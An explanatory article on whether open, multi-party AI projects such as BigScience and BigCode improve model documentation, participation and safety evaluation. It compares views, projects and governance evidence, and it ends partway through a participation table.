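# Does open, multi-party AI development improve model documentation and safety analysis?

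## What open, multi-party AI development is

Open, multi-party AI development means building an AI model in public, with people from several independent organisations sharing the work and at least some of the decisions. Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots, come from a single organisation that trains the model and then decides what to release. Since about 2020, a small number of projects have instead pooled data, code and computing time from volunteers, universities, non-profits and companies. The organisers say this approach produces better documentation, brings in a wider range of people and leads to a more thorough search for risks.

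Openness is about what a developer releases, and multi-party development is about who builds the model and who has a say in how it is built. A model can be open without being multi-party, since many companies train models privately and then give them away.

### From closed to fully open

A language model's core is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Rebuilding the model, or finding out why it behaves as it does, usually also requires the training data and code.

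The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, describes seven levels of access to a model. At the first level, nobody outside the developer can use the model. At the second, people can use it only through a particular app. At the third, programmers can query it through a programming interface, and at the fourth, customers can also fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own examples. At the fifth, anyone can download the weights. The sixth adds the data and code under a licence that forbids some uses, and the seventh removes those restrictions. People often call the first four levels "closed".

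Three terms cover most of this range. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights and offers the model through a product or programming interface, as Anthropic does with its Claude Fable models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the data and code come too, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and code, so that outsiders can inspect and rebuild it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit research institute, released five fully open models on 30 November 2026. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the release includes evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use the checkpoints to see when in training an ability appeared.

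The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion weights, which is small, and Ai2 built it for researchers with modest equipment. Fully open models often differ from the leading closed ones in size, cost and purpose as well as in openness, so comparisons between them require care.

People often use these terms interchangeably. Many developers call their releases "open source", which has a stricter meaning in software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, asks AI developers for the weights, the code, and either the training data or a detailed account of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with that standard in August 2026 and found that none provided the required information about data. In headlines and statistics, then, "open" AI nearly always means open-weight.

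Bengio and colleagues place BLOOM, a large multilingual model from 2022, one level below fully open because its licence prohibits certain uses. But the materials matter more than the licence for checking how a model was developed, and BLOOM counts as fully open by the definition above.

### Openness is not the same as shared development

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. It describes the usual pattern as "develop-then-release": a team trains its model with little outside collaboration, and the public gets involved once the weights are released. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who advises the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, makes the same point on the website of its *Project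 Tapestry* (2026): "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." The interviews support his claim, though the coalition has a reason to put it strongly because it is promoting an alternative.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four cases.

| | Outside parties take part before release | One organisation works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | BigScience: a large group of researchers built BLOOM together and released weights, data and code | DeepSeek: one company trains its models and then releases the weights |
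| **Closed** | OpenAI: the company keeps the weights of its main models but lets selected outsiders test them | Google's Flamingo: the company built the model and gave the public no access |

The OpenAI cell does not fully qualify as multi-party development, because outside testers can report what they find but do not choose the training data or decide when to release. It still matters because if closed developers with outside testers examine risks as thoroughly as open collaborations do, the testers may be what helps, and neither open weights nor shared development would be necessary. The cells classify releases rather than companies, since OpenAI also released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025.

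Where multi-party development begins is partly a matter of definition. Linåker and colleagues use "open collaboration" broadly enough to include indirect forms, so someone who adapts a finished model for a new language is collaborating with its developer. That is reasonable for studying how an ecosystem works, but too broad for asking whether shared development improves documentation, because the person adapting the model had no influence on what the developer wrote down.

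The stage at which outsiders join also matters. A model first learns from a huge body of text (pre-training), and developers then teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests (post-training). In the interviews, open collaboration in pre-training was mostly on datasets, software and tests, and there was relatively little in post-training. A project can therefore be open and collaborative in many respects while a small core team does the work that most directly affects the model's safety behaviour.

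These interviews cannot show how common shared development is, because the researchers chose projects for variety. They started with a list of 250 heavily downloaded models, found no community-driven projects on it, and added some from their own knowledge of the field. The absence of such projects from the list indicates that communities generally do not build the open models people use most.

Most published statistics do not separate open models developed by one organization from those developed by several. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Someone running a DeepSeek model and someone running a model from a public consortium would both count as users of open models. Such figures can therefore support claims about openness but not about the number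 of parties involved. Linåker and colleagues also note that researchers had not systematically studied how open language model projects collaborate.

### The main projects

Most of the evidence on shared or fully open development comes from a few programmes. Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models, coordinated BigScience, a year-long research workshop, with French government support. The workshop's more than one thousand contributors produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that writes in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. In 2022, Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow started BigCode, which applied a similar method to models that write computer code.

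EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers and became a non-profit research institute. It made the Pythia models, which researchers have used widely to study how language models learn, and the LM Evaluation Harness, a shared tool for running the same tests on different models.

Ai2's Olmo family is fully open but comes from one institute, so it is in the same cell of the table as DeepSeek, although Ai2 releases far more. Ai2 released *Olmo 3* in November 2025 with the whole development process and a way to trace the model back to its training data. Comparing Olmo with BLOOM is useful because, if Olmo's documentation is as good, openness or Ai2's own standards would be a likelier explanation for that quality than the number of parties.

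Apertus is a fully open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, a collaboration between two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The collaborators are established public institutions rather than volunteers. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website offers the model in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. The journalist Ibrahim (2026) reported in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the model was downloaded more than four million times in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks still made it hard for Apertus to compete.

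Project Tapestry, the AI Alliance's own programme, is at a much earlier stage. Its members want to train a shared model across institutions that keep their data local and exchange only weights. The AI Alliance argues that open-weight releases have widened access but left core decisions about training data, objectives, architecture and evaluation with the institutions that originate the models. On 1 September 2026 it reported first results from two trials across India, Australia and the United States. The method worked, but merging the sites' weights half as often made the result about a third worse. The Indian site, which had more computing power, also finished its data first and incorporated only a couple of updates from its Australian partner. These findings concern the mechanics of joint training and do not show whether it leads to better documentation or safer models.

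### Model cards, datasheets and evaluations

Model cards and datasheets come up throughout the debate. A model card is a structured document describing a model's intended uses, evaluation results, limitations and risks. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and asked developers to report performance separately for different groups of people and conditions, since a good average can hide poor results for some. A datasheet does a similar job for a dataset. Gebru and colleagues took the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing how they perform and under what conditions. Their datasheet is a list of questions covering why the dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, which uses suit it and who maintains it.

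Neither document requires open weights. A company can publish a long, candid card for a closed model, or release weights with hardly any explanation. Researchers use "transparency" to mean public access to information about a model and its developer, not access to the model itself.

Much of a model card's content comes from evaluations, which Bengio and colleagues define as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. The developer runs the test and reports the result in a first-party evaluation, while someone else does both in a third-party evaluation. The developer knows the system best and can test it earliest, but it also has an interest in a good result and decides what to publish. An audit is a formal check of whether an organisation or system complies with a standard or policy.

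Openness affects what a third party is able to find out. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, work through the obstacles that closed models create:

- The provider can change the model under the same name. On one test of recognising prime numbers, results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions.
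- The tester sees the behaviour of a whole product, which may include hidden instructions, filters and web search. If it refuses a dangerous request, nobody outside can tell whether the model refused or a filter stepped in.
- A chat product returns only text, while many methods for judging how confident a model is need the probabilities that it assigns to its possible answers.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can keep using the same version, run it without the surrounding product and read its output probabilities. Studying the model's internal workings requires the weights, and sometimes the training data or code too. Testers can still prove that a closed model can do something harmful, because they need only get it to do so once.

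This argument is about what outsiders could do with open weights, and whether they do it depends on whether anyone has the time, money and interest. Bengio and colleagues write that a wider pool of researchers makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will identify harmful flaws.

### Documentation, participation and risk evaluation

The claim that open, multi-party development brings improvement covers three outcomes, and a project can do well on one and badly on another.

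Documentation is the written record that a developer publishes about a model, its data and its known limits. Risk documentation covers limitations, biases and foreseeable harms. One way to measure documentation is to count how many questions it answers from a fixed yes-or-no list, such as whether the developer names its data sources. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a recurring study of developers, does this with 100 indicators. This method rewards disclosure and is easy to repeat, but a vague answer may earn the same point as an excellent one.

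Participation means that people outside the lead organisation take part in the work and in the decisions. A simple measure is the share of contributors who come from outside. A more demanding measure is the share of major decisions, on data, licence or release, in which outside contributors had a vote. The two measures can differ widely, since a project may have hundreds of outsiders label data while its core team makes every important choice.

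Risk evaluation is the testing of a model for harmful abilities, failures and biases. One can measure its coverage by listing the relevant hazards in advance and counting those for which someone has published a test with its method and results, recording whether the developer or a third party ran each test. Coverage does not guarantee that the tests measure the right thing. In the Tapestry trials, further training on culturally specific text changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use, so an evaluator who relied on the surveys alone would have recorded a success.

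None of these measures assesses safety, since a model card can accurately describe a dangerous flaw that remains in the model. Good documentation may improve safety indirectly, by warning users away from unsuitable tasks or showing other developers what to fix, but only if people read it and act on it. With open weights, as Bengio and colleagues explain, users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it on harmful examples, and a developer that learns of a problem after release cannot recall existing copies or make anyone install a corrected version.

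## The main views on whether it helps

Three views dominate the discussion. The organisers of collaborative projects think that openness and a wide range of contributors improve both documentation and safety work (the collaboration view). The researchers behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) think that a developer discloses as much as it chooses to, whether or not it releases its weights (the priority view). Other researchers think that open ecosystems divide responsibility among so many parties that important work goes undone (the diffusion view). These views conflict less than they seem to, partly because the people who hold them have different kinds of project in mind.

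### The collaboration view

BigScience, the workshop that built BLOOM, began as a reaction to how companies were training large models. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), who helped run the project, object in *BigScience* that companies trained these models privately, without oversight from other researchers or from the people the models were most likely to hurt. They wanted an alternative to the "train first, ask questions later" approach, in which ethics amounts to damage control.

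Because contributors lived on several continents, the organisers put "asynchronous written communication first", so people left comments that others could answer hours later. Everyone in the project could read the working documents by default, and contributors settled many technical questions in written discussions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Before going ahead with a decision, the group had to address the concerns of everyone directly affected or with relevant expertise. The organisers chose this method to include people, not to produce better model cards, but it gives a good reason to expect better records. Members of a scattered group have to write down what they decided and why, while colleagues in one office can settle the same question in conversation without recording it.

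However, comments only become documentation once someone turns them into an account that a stranger can follow. Akiki and colleagues found that they still needed live meetings to convey anything nuanced.

The organisers also wanted more disciplines involved. BigScience started with 10 proposed working groups and ended with 30, which covered data governance, evaluation, ethics and law as well as engineering. Philosophers and lawyers laid the groundwork for an ethical charter and for BLOOM's licence, and 30 legal scholars spent a week studying the laws that might apply to such a model. The organisers admit that a much smaller team could have trained a multilingual model. This is perhaps the best argument for their approach, because a team that recruits only the people it needs for training will have nobody whose job is to ask about consent, bias or the law. Timing matters too, because a lawyer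 who joins after training can comment on the data but can hardly change it. BigScience therefore approached outside organisations while its goals were still open. But the project had a fixed slot on a French supercomputer, so groups that should have worked in sequence had to work in parallel. Data governance, for example, should have been settled before anyone looked for sources.

Ai2's case for openness does not depend on having many parties. According to Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024), when outside researchers break through a closed model's safeguards, they report the problem, the company may or may not act on it, and nobody outside learns what changed. The resulting fixes tend to patch one narrow behaviour at a time. If outsiders have the data, weights and evaluation methods, they can look for the cause of a fault and publish a remedy that other developers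 can use. In *Innovation & Safety Are Products of Open Source* (2024), Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and Mark Surman of Mozilla argue that building in public "creates accountability", presumably because people take more care when others can check their work.

More than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists made a broader version of the argument at a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report the meeting's conclusion that openness can improve safety through independent scrutiny, fixes that many people develop separately, and oversight that reflects more than one culture. They compare open models with security software that both attackers and defenders can use. The US cybersecurity agency CISA sees a general consensus that publishing such software helps defenders more than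 attackers. The comparison is weaker for model weights, because a program's owner can issue a corrected version when a published tool exposes a flaw, but a developer cannot recall downloaded weights.

### The priority view

The FMTI researchers focus on the work that disclosure requires. To answer the index's 100 questions, a company has to gather information from several internal teams, decide what it can safely publish and respond to follow-up queries. A company can release weights without doing any of this, so it will assign people to the job only if it values transparency.

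Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) support this reading in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, where they argue that AI developers disclose very different amounts despite facing similar pressures to keep quiet. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to discuss training data, and companies may regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage. Yet some companies disclose almost everything on a topic and others almost nothing, so these pressures evidently neither force companies to be open about their practices nor stop them. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025), the researchers' summary for general readers, concludes that practices depend mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

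On this view, openness is neither necessary nor sufficient for transparency. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, kept its main model's weights closed but disclosed a great deal in the 2025 index, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released weights but disclosed much less. These examples are enough to show this, but they don't rule out the weaker claim that openness makes good disclosure more likely. Wan and colleagues find that the two tend to go together.

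Wan and colleagues suggest that customers partly explain why some companies care more about documentation than others. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may ask what data went into it and how the developer tested it. Someone who uses a chatbot at home is less able to use that information. They also point out that good results on capability tests help sell a model, whereas a published list of its risks could help someone sue. A company might therefore disclose more about its model's capabilities than about its risks.

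The researchers infer a company's priorities largely from what it discloses, so the explanation is circular if "priority" only means "discloses a lot". Separate evidence would strengthen the argument, such as how many staff worked on documentation or what the company had promised before release. The 2025 index also scores only companies, so applying its lesson to a volunteer collaboration is an extrapolation, though a natural one. BigScience named openness, inclusion and responsibility as its values when it applied for computing time, and people with those values might have documented a model carefully even if they had all worked for one employer.

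### The diffusion view

A company that offers a closed model through its own service can monitor how people use the model and cut off those who break the rules. With open weights, one developer may release a model, a second fine-tune it, a third compress it to run on a laptop, and a fourth build an app on the result. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, argue that safety information gets lost as models pass between developers. The original model card may not accompany the altered versions, and even if it does, it describes the model as it was before the changes. Developers also train models on text that other models generated, often without disclosing this in any standard way. Users then cannot tell whether a model's tendency to refuse certain requests came from its own developer or from someone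 else's system.

Chae and colleagues also describe gaps in the rules. Hugging Face's model card template has a section on risks, but developers can leave it empty. Some developers publish a policy that forbids dangerous uses, then release the weights under a standard open-source licence, such as Apache 2.0, that gives everyone broad rights to use the model. The licence often overrides the policy, and US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a user could reach only through a link and never accepted. European law requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, but it generally exempts models under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk. The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training computation exceeds a certain amount.

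A second part of the argument is that open projects may not have the time and skill for the work. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, study open-source projects on Hugging Face, where contributors may be looking for enjoyment, reputation or a better job. Small teams of volunteers and short-term contributors may lack the money and expertise for thorough evaluation. Guidelines for model cards often divide the work among developers, specialists in social effects and managers, but on many projects one person would have to fill all three roles. Public leaderboards reward high test scores but not frank accounts of a model's failures. Chakraborti and colleagues add that developers may fear losing users if they disclose too much.

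People in a long chain can also assume that someone else will handle a problem. In *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 17 developers described how they document generative models on open-source platforms. One saw no need to report a model's biases because the training dataset was public, and guessed that "there might be people who are doing it". Another developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into every model card to protect itself from liability. Neither attitude is unreasonable for an individual, but nobody tests the model if everyone in the chain shares it.

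The obvious remedy is to make somebody responsible, but legal scholars have long complained that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices cost a lot and inform almost nobody. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers of model cards are mostly technical people who can use the information, though they accept that a template with too many questions would be self-defeating. They also concede that developers will tend to describe their own models favourably, and recommend outside audits as a check.

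Much of the apparent conflict with the collaboration view arises because the two sides use different examples. BigScience had working groups, chairs, a charter and paid programme managers, so its members could assign a task and notice if nobody did it. The developers in a chain of altered models may never have spoken to each other. Both cases involve many parties, but only BigScience was multi-party development. Someone could consistently believe that organised collaborations document their models well and that developers in the wider ecosystem document theirs badly.

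### Do open or collaborative developers document more?

The views lead to different expectations on four questions. The most basic is whether open or collaborative developers write more down. If the collaboration view is right, they should document more on average than closed developers, especially about training data and the reasons for decisions. Supporters of this view would disagree about Olmo. Ai2's argument implies that Olmo's documentation can match BLOOM's, while the argument from remote working implies that BLOOM's should be better, because its contributors had to explain themselves to people in other organisations.

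If the priority view is right, documentation quality should vary widely both among developers that release weights and among those that don't, with a good deal of overlap between the two groups. Whether a developer releases weights would then reveal little about the quality of its documents. The diffusion view implies a few well-documented models at the top and many sparsely documented ones below, with less information each time someone alters a model and passes it on. Risk sections would suffer most, since they take the most expertise and bring the least reward. An average across all open models could therefore look poor even if every organised collaboration did well.

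### Does wide participation reach the decisions?

The benefits that BigScience's organisers describe depend on ethicists, lawyers and speakers of many languages being able to change what the project does. If they are right, there should be evidence that people outside the core team changed decisions about data, licensing or release. The priority view suggests that the lead organisation will settle the important questions, and that outsiders will have influence where its leaders want them to. On the diffusion view, the danger is that no one has clear authority, so difficult tasks are left undone or fall to whoever has staff available.

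Supporters of collaboration acknowledge the difficulty. Akiki and colleagues write that when seeking consensus conflicted with a deadline, Hugging Face often committed its own resources to solve the problem, and they doubt that the project would have achieved as much without those resources. Supplying resources can give an organisation considerable influence, even if it doesn't overrule anyone. One of the field's remaining gaps, according to François and colleagues, is that the communities most affected by AI harms have too few ways to take part.

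Releasing a model openly does not necessarily give the people who use it a say over its training data. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, imagine an organisation that builds a language model for a minority dialect and releases the weights, code and data so that speakers can adapt it. If a third organisation owns the training data, the speakers may be unable to have their own material removed, even though they can change their copy of the model.

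### Does openness produce more risk evaluation, or shift it to outsiders?

Open weights make it easier for outsiders to test a model. The collaboration view implies that their tests will add to the developer's own, increasing the total amount of testing. The diffusion view implies that developers will test less because they expect others to do it, and that those others often won't. The priority view implies that the developer's own testing should depend on its customers, legal concerns and values, and that releasing the weights should have little effect on it.

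An assessment therefore needs to count both the tests that developers publish and those by outsiders. Showing that outsiders are allowed to run tests is also not enough. Paris and Rismani distinguish between the terms of a release, what it enables people to do, and the benefits that are supposed to follow. For example, a licence may let anyone modify a model when few people can afford the computing power to do so.

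Shifting some of the work to users can be reasonable, because a developer cannot test a general-purpose model in every hospital, school and call centre that might adopt it. One developer whom Tang and colleagues interviewed told users to check performance again in their own setting, which is sensible advice if they have the means to follow it. Users of open models may also have more to do than users of closed ones. François and colleagues note that most closed models that companies offer through a programming interface come with some safety filters built in, while people who deploy open models often have to find and combine their own.

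### Is openness the cause of any difference?

If open developers do document their models better, the collaboration view credits openness itself, which exposes developers to scrutiny and forces collaborators to write things down. The priority view attributes the difference to a selection effect, in which organisations that already value transparency may be more likely both to release their weights and to write good documentation. In that case, persuading a secretive company to release its weights would not make it more forthcoming.

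These explanations lead to different predictions about developers that change course. If openness improves documentation, a company that begins releasing weights should document its models better, even if its customers and leadership stay the same. If disclosure depends on a company's priorities instead, the company could disclose much less after a change of strategy while its weights remain open. In the diffusion view, openness also has an effect, but it can make documentation worse, because a developer that gives up control of its model may feel, or legally be, less responsible for explaining it.

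The effects of openness may also vary by setting. Paris and Rismani argue that they depend on who receives a model, what resources those people have to work with it and who keeps control of its parts. If so, the same release could improve scrutiny among well-funded researchers without helping people who use the model in a poorly funded clinic, and an average across both groups would hide that difference.

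## Who takes part and who decides

Outsiders can improve a model's documentation or safety only if they do some of the work and have some influence over decisions. Participation figures are easy to find, but the most widely quoted ones are too high. There is less evidence about influence, and most of it comes from people who helped run the projects.

### How many people take part

More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, the workshop that built BLOOM, and gained access to its discussions. Akiki and colleagues could trace 365 people, about 30 per cent of that number, who had contributed directly to the models, data and other material that the project released. The usual figure of more than a thousand contributors is therefore closer to the number who registered than to the number known to have worked on BLOOM. The geographical figures also differ. Linåker and colleagues repeat a count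 of 66 nations, but the 308 traced contributors whose location the organisers could map lived in 38 countries.

Registration is a poor measure of participation because joining takes a few minutes and requires no commitment. Leaders of three open AI communities told Ding, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access*, that many members "lurk", reading messages and sitting in on meetings without contributing. The leaders see nothing wrong with this, since it lets people get to know a project before committing time. But it can inflate membership figures. SpeakLeash, a Polish non-profit that builds the Bielik language models, has more than 3,500 passive members on its discussion server and about 100 active ones.

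However, 365 is probably too low. A lawyer who talks a group out of using a risky source may leave no record, unlike someone who writes code or edits a dataset. BigScience also welcomed research that did not contribute to BLOOM, such as work on biomedical data and historical texts. The number of active participants must lie between the two figures.

Akiki and colleagues do not report how many of the 365 people authored the project's papers or chaired its working groups. Each of the 30 groups had "a few" chairs, which suggests very roughly 60 to 120 chairs, or fewer if some people chaired more than one group.

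Evidence about contributors' fields comes from an exit survey that only 24 people answered. Most were computer scientists, many of whom had also studied another subject, such as linguistics, statistics or law. Few came from outside computing altogether, and most respondents said they had worked with other computer scientists. They rated communication within their own groups highly and communication between groups much lower. This sample is too small to establish the make-up of such a large project, but weak communication between groups would count against the collaboration view, because an ethicist can influence the training data only if the people choosing the data hear what the ethicist has to say.

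BigCode, the later project for models that write computer code, was more selective. Applicants needed a professional research background and time to commit, so programmers whose public code trained the model could not join on that basis alone. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports 675 participants from 62 countries in May 2023. Of these, 222 came from the United States, and more than half came from the five countries with the most participants.

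Hughes and colleagues also estimate how much work people did, which is reported less often than a headcount and gives a better sense of scale. Staff of the two host companies, ServiceNow and Hugging Face, put in the equivalent of six full-time employees for the length of the project, and volunteers put in at least as much. Six full-time jobs shared among roughly 600 people comes to about 25 minutes a week each, though some people surely did far more than others.

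BigCode also paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries to mark names, passwords and other private information in samples of code, so that the project could train a tool to find and remove it. Their work directly affected privacy, but Hughes and colleagues describe no role for them in the project's decisions. Counting them alongside the registered participants would triple the participation figure without adding anyone known to have a say in those decisions.

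### How BigScience and BigCode made decisions

BigScience grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and representatives of the two French bodies that build and run the Jean Zay supercomputer. They quickly settled on a language model with around 100 billion weights. Most volunteers joined later, after the decision to build a large model had been made. The supercomputer's schedule then set the deadline for preparing the training data.

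Within those limits, the working groups had real freedom to act. Members could start new groups, and the chairs held calls every two weeks to keep people informed of decisions that affected them. The organisers also tried to recruit chairs from a range of backgrounds, and asked individual participants what would make it easier for them to serve. The project used a questionnaire to consult participants on the latest version of the ethical charter. This reached people who had no time for long discussions, but gave them less chance to debate individual points.

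Interviews by Linåker and colleagues show that much of the work and control remained with Hugging Face. Between 12 and 45 people worked full-time on BigScience, most of the company's employees took part, and only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators. Wolf, its chief science officer, had the final say. This is compatible with the organisers' account of decision by consensus, because a group can agree on most things even when one person can overrule it. Neither account covers how often he did so.

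Not everyone wanted the volunteers to have more control. An interviewee from EleutherAI, the non-profit behind the Pythia models, thought BigScience's committees took too much time and produced compromise instead of agreement. In the exit survey, most respondents who suggested changes wanted more steering, more funding or the chance to join earlier.

BigCode had a clearer hierarchy. ServiceNow and Hugging Face signed an agreement that set the project's scope, and one person from each company led its steering committee. The initial core team supporting them also came entirely from the two companies. The committee set the research strategy, and new working groups needed its approval. Disagreements went first to the members of a group, then to its leader, and to the committee only as a last resort.

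The organisers made several important choices before the community formed. ServiceNow spent months collecting openly licensed code from GitHub before the project's launch in September 2022, and the organisers had already set the goal of matching Codex, an OpenAI model. The two companies leading the project also supplied the computing power. Participants still made substantial changes. Legal specialists identified 193 types of licence that allowed reuse, which helped the project to more than double its dataset. The project also built a much broader set of tests than the two it had first planned to use.

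People outside BigCode gained one definite power, to have their own code removed from the dataset. By the time the project prepared the data for StarCoder, its main model, 44 people had done so. That is a tiny number for such a large dataset, but it is hard to interpret because programmers had to hear about the project before they could object. Some of those who opted out said BigCode should have asked for permission first. None of the 50 people in interviews and workshops wanted to opt out, but the organisers found them through research organisations and events on open data, where support for sharing is likely to be high.

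### Collaboration widens after the early decisions

Linåker and colleagues studied 14 projects, which helps to show whether other projects concentrate control in the same way. They interviewed 17 people, six from their list of popular models and eleven from projects they added for variety. They recruited people by email and through personal contacts, and interviews usually lasted 30 to 60 minutes. One researcher labelled the themes in each transcript and another checked the labels. No major new themes were emerging after ten interviews, but the team continued to include a wider range of projects. One of the four authors works at Hugging Face, which coordinated BigScience and built another of the models in the sample.

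The researchers found that collaboration is selective and centralised before a model's release, then widens once people can download it. This pattern of participation varied more between the early and late stages of each project than between projects. Training takes rare expertise and expensive computing, and a change to one part of the process can disrupt the rest. SpeakLeash's own staff do most of its training, for example, because few people in Poland have the necessary skills. Outsiders can more easily contribute a test for a particular language, because they can write it without changing the model.

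Many decisions that affect a model's risks fall in the selective period. Before release, developers choose what data to leave out, how carefully to remove personal information, which requests the model should refuse and which uses the licence will forbid. Hughes and colleagues write that nobody has a reliable way to remove specific information from a trained model, so the BigCode project had to strip out private details before training. Programmers who opted out after training could keep their code out of later versions of the dataset, but StarCoder had already been trained on it.

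Late participants can still influence the next model. An interviewee from Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, said that outside researchers had investigated "glitch tokens", fragments of text that make a model fail in strange but repeatable ways. The researchers traced the failures partly to fragments that rarely appeared in the training data, which is much easier to check when the developer has published that data. Ai2 followed up the finding and says that this improved its models. But outsiders can have this influence only if the developer builds another model and still has people to act on their findings. BigScience wound down most of its organised work in May 2022, before it released BLOOM in July.

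A few outsiders who join early may do more for safety than thousands who arrive after release. BigCode's legal and ethics working group, for instance, helped design the plans for collecting and managing data.

### How people come to lead

Ding and colleagues studied how members move from joining a community to leading part of it. They interviewed leaders of BigScience and of two communities that do not build models. One is *The Turing Way*, a handbook on good research practice written by more than 400 volunteers. The other is a Mozilla working group on trustworthy AI with a similar number of members, whose projects start each autumn and lead up to the Mozilla Festival in the spring. Ding and colleagues do not report how many leaders they interviewed.

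People often found these communities through a well-known member or the reputation of the organisation behind them. They usually became leaders when an existing leader invited them or when they took responsibility for an important piece of work. But Hugging Face hired people for some of BigScience's leading roles, as the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, did for *The Turing Way*. Paid leaders managed money and logistics and kept work moving during office hours, which volunteers with other jobs would struggle to do. Any member could propose a project and recruit others to it, but in the Mozilla group a core team chose the projects.

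These findings show that a volunteer can gain influence, but not how likely that is. The researchers spoke only to leaders, so they would have missed anyone who objected to a decision, got nowhere and left. There is a hint of such difficulties in BigScience's survey, where people who joined late complained that the number of groups and channels made it hard to find their place. Mistakes are also easier to fix in the handbook than in a language model. The handbook's volunteers can join at any time and rewrite a chapter they think is wrong, while BigScience had only one slot to train BLOOM.

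The studies of these projects are not fully independent, because several share authors and some of those authors are insiders. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face is an author of the BigScience account, the BigCode governance card and the study of three communities. Jennifer Ding is an author of the governance card, the three-community study and the 14-project study. Insiders know things that outsiders would miss, and they have reported some unflattering facts, including that Hugging Face had the final say over BLOOM. But someone with no stake in the projects might have looked harder for members who felt ignored.

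### Dependence on one convener

BigScience relied on Hugging Face partly because BigScience never became a formal organisation. The organisers considered setting one up but thought it would take too long. Because the project stayed informal, researchers at companies could join as individuals without asking their managers to approve a partnership. But the project could not pay contributors or raise its own money for anything except computing. When volunteers could not meet a deadline, Hugging Face was the obvious organisation to step in.

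Other projects have reduced their dependence on a single company, though usually by relying on someone else. OpenGPT-X, which built the Teuken models, involved ten German organisations under a grant agreement that gave each partner defined tasks. The Technical University of Dresden, for example, handled evaluation. A partner with a written responsibility for testing is in a stronger position than a volunteer, but the arrangement lasts only as long as the grant. Masakhane, a volunteer community for African languages, hired a community manager because volunteers kept leaving.

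Hugging Face may soon have a new owner. On 27 August 2026, *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports* (Nolan, 2026) relayed a story in the technology publication The Information that the chipmaker Nvidia was buying the company. Nvidia announced the deal on 3 September, according to *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026).

Nvidia expects its Hugging Face deal to close in the first half of 2027, and the US Justice Department is asking how it would affect competition. Officials want to know whether Nvidia would gain control of a key route for distributing AI models and could use it to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

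Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to models from every developer and not to require its own hardware. These promises do not commit it to lending staff or computing power to projects like BigScience. Nvidia, which describes itself as the platform's largest contributor of open models and data, would own the site where its competitors publish their models and the model card template that many of them use. But it has far more money and computing power than Hugging Face, and could make large collaborations easier to run if it chose to. The future of BigScience's successors would then depend on the priorities of a company that had no part in setting the original project's values.

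### From registering to deciding

The available figures are easier to understand when participation is divided into four levels of increasing influence over the project. People register when they sign up, contribute when they produce something the project uses, review when they check or comment on other people's work before a decision, and decide when they have a vote or a veto. They do not have to go through the levels in order, so someone can review without having contributed anything else.

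The table also includes Aya, a multilingual project run by Cohere for AI, the non-profit arm of the AI company Cohere. The figures for Aya, SpeakLeash and OpenGPT-X come from Linåker and colleagues.

| Project | Registered | Contributed | Reviewed | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | Over 1,200 people | 365 traced | Members commented on shared documents; number unknown | Working groups by consensus, with the final say at Hugging Face |
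| BigCode | 675 people | Work equal to at least 12 full-time jobs, about half by volunteers | Members discussed work in groups; number unknown | Working groups first, then a committee led by the two host companies |
| SpeakLeash | Over 3,500 people | About 100 active members | Over 60,000 survey responses on toxic text; number of people unknown | Founders made the critical decisions about training |
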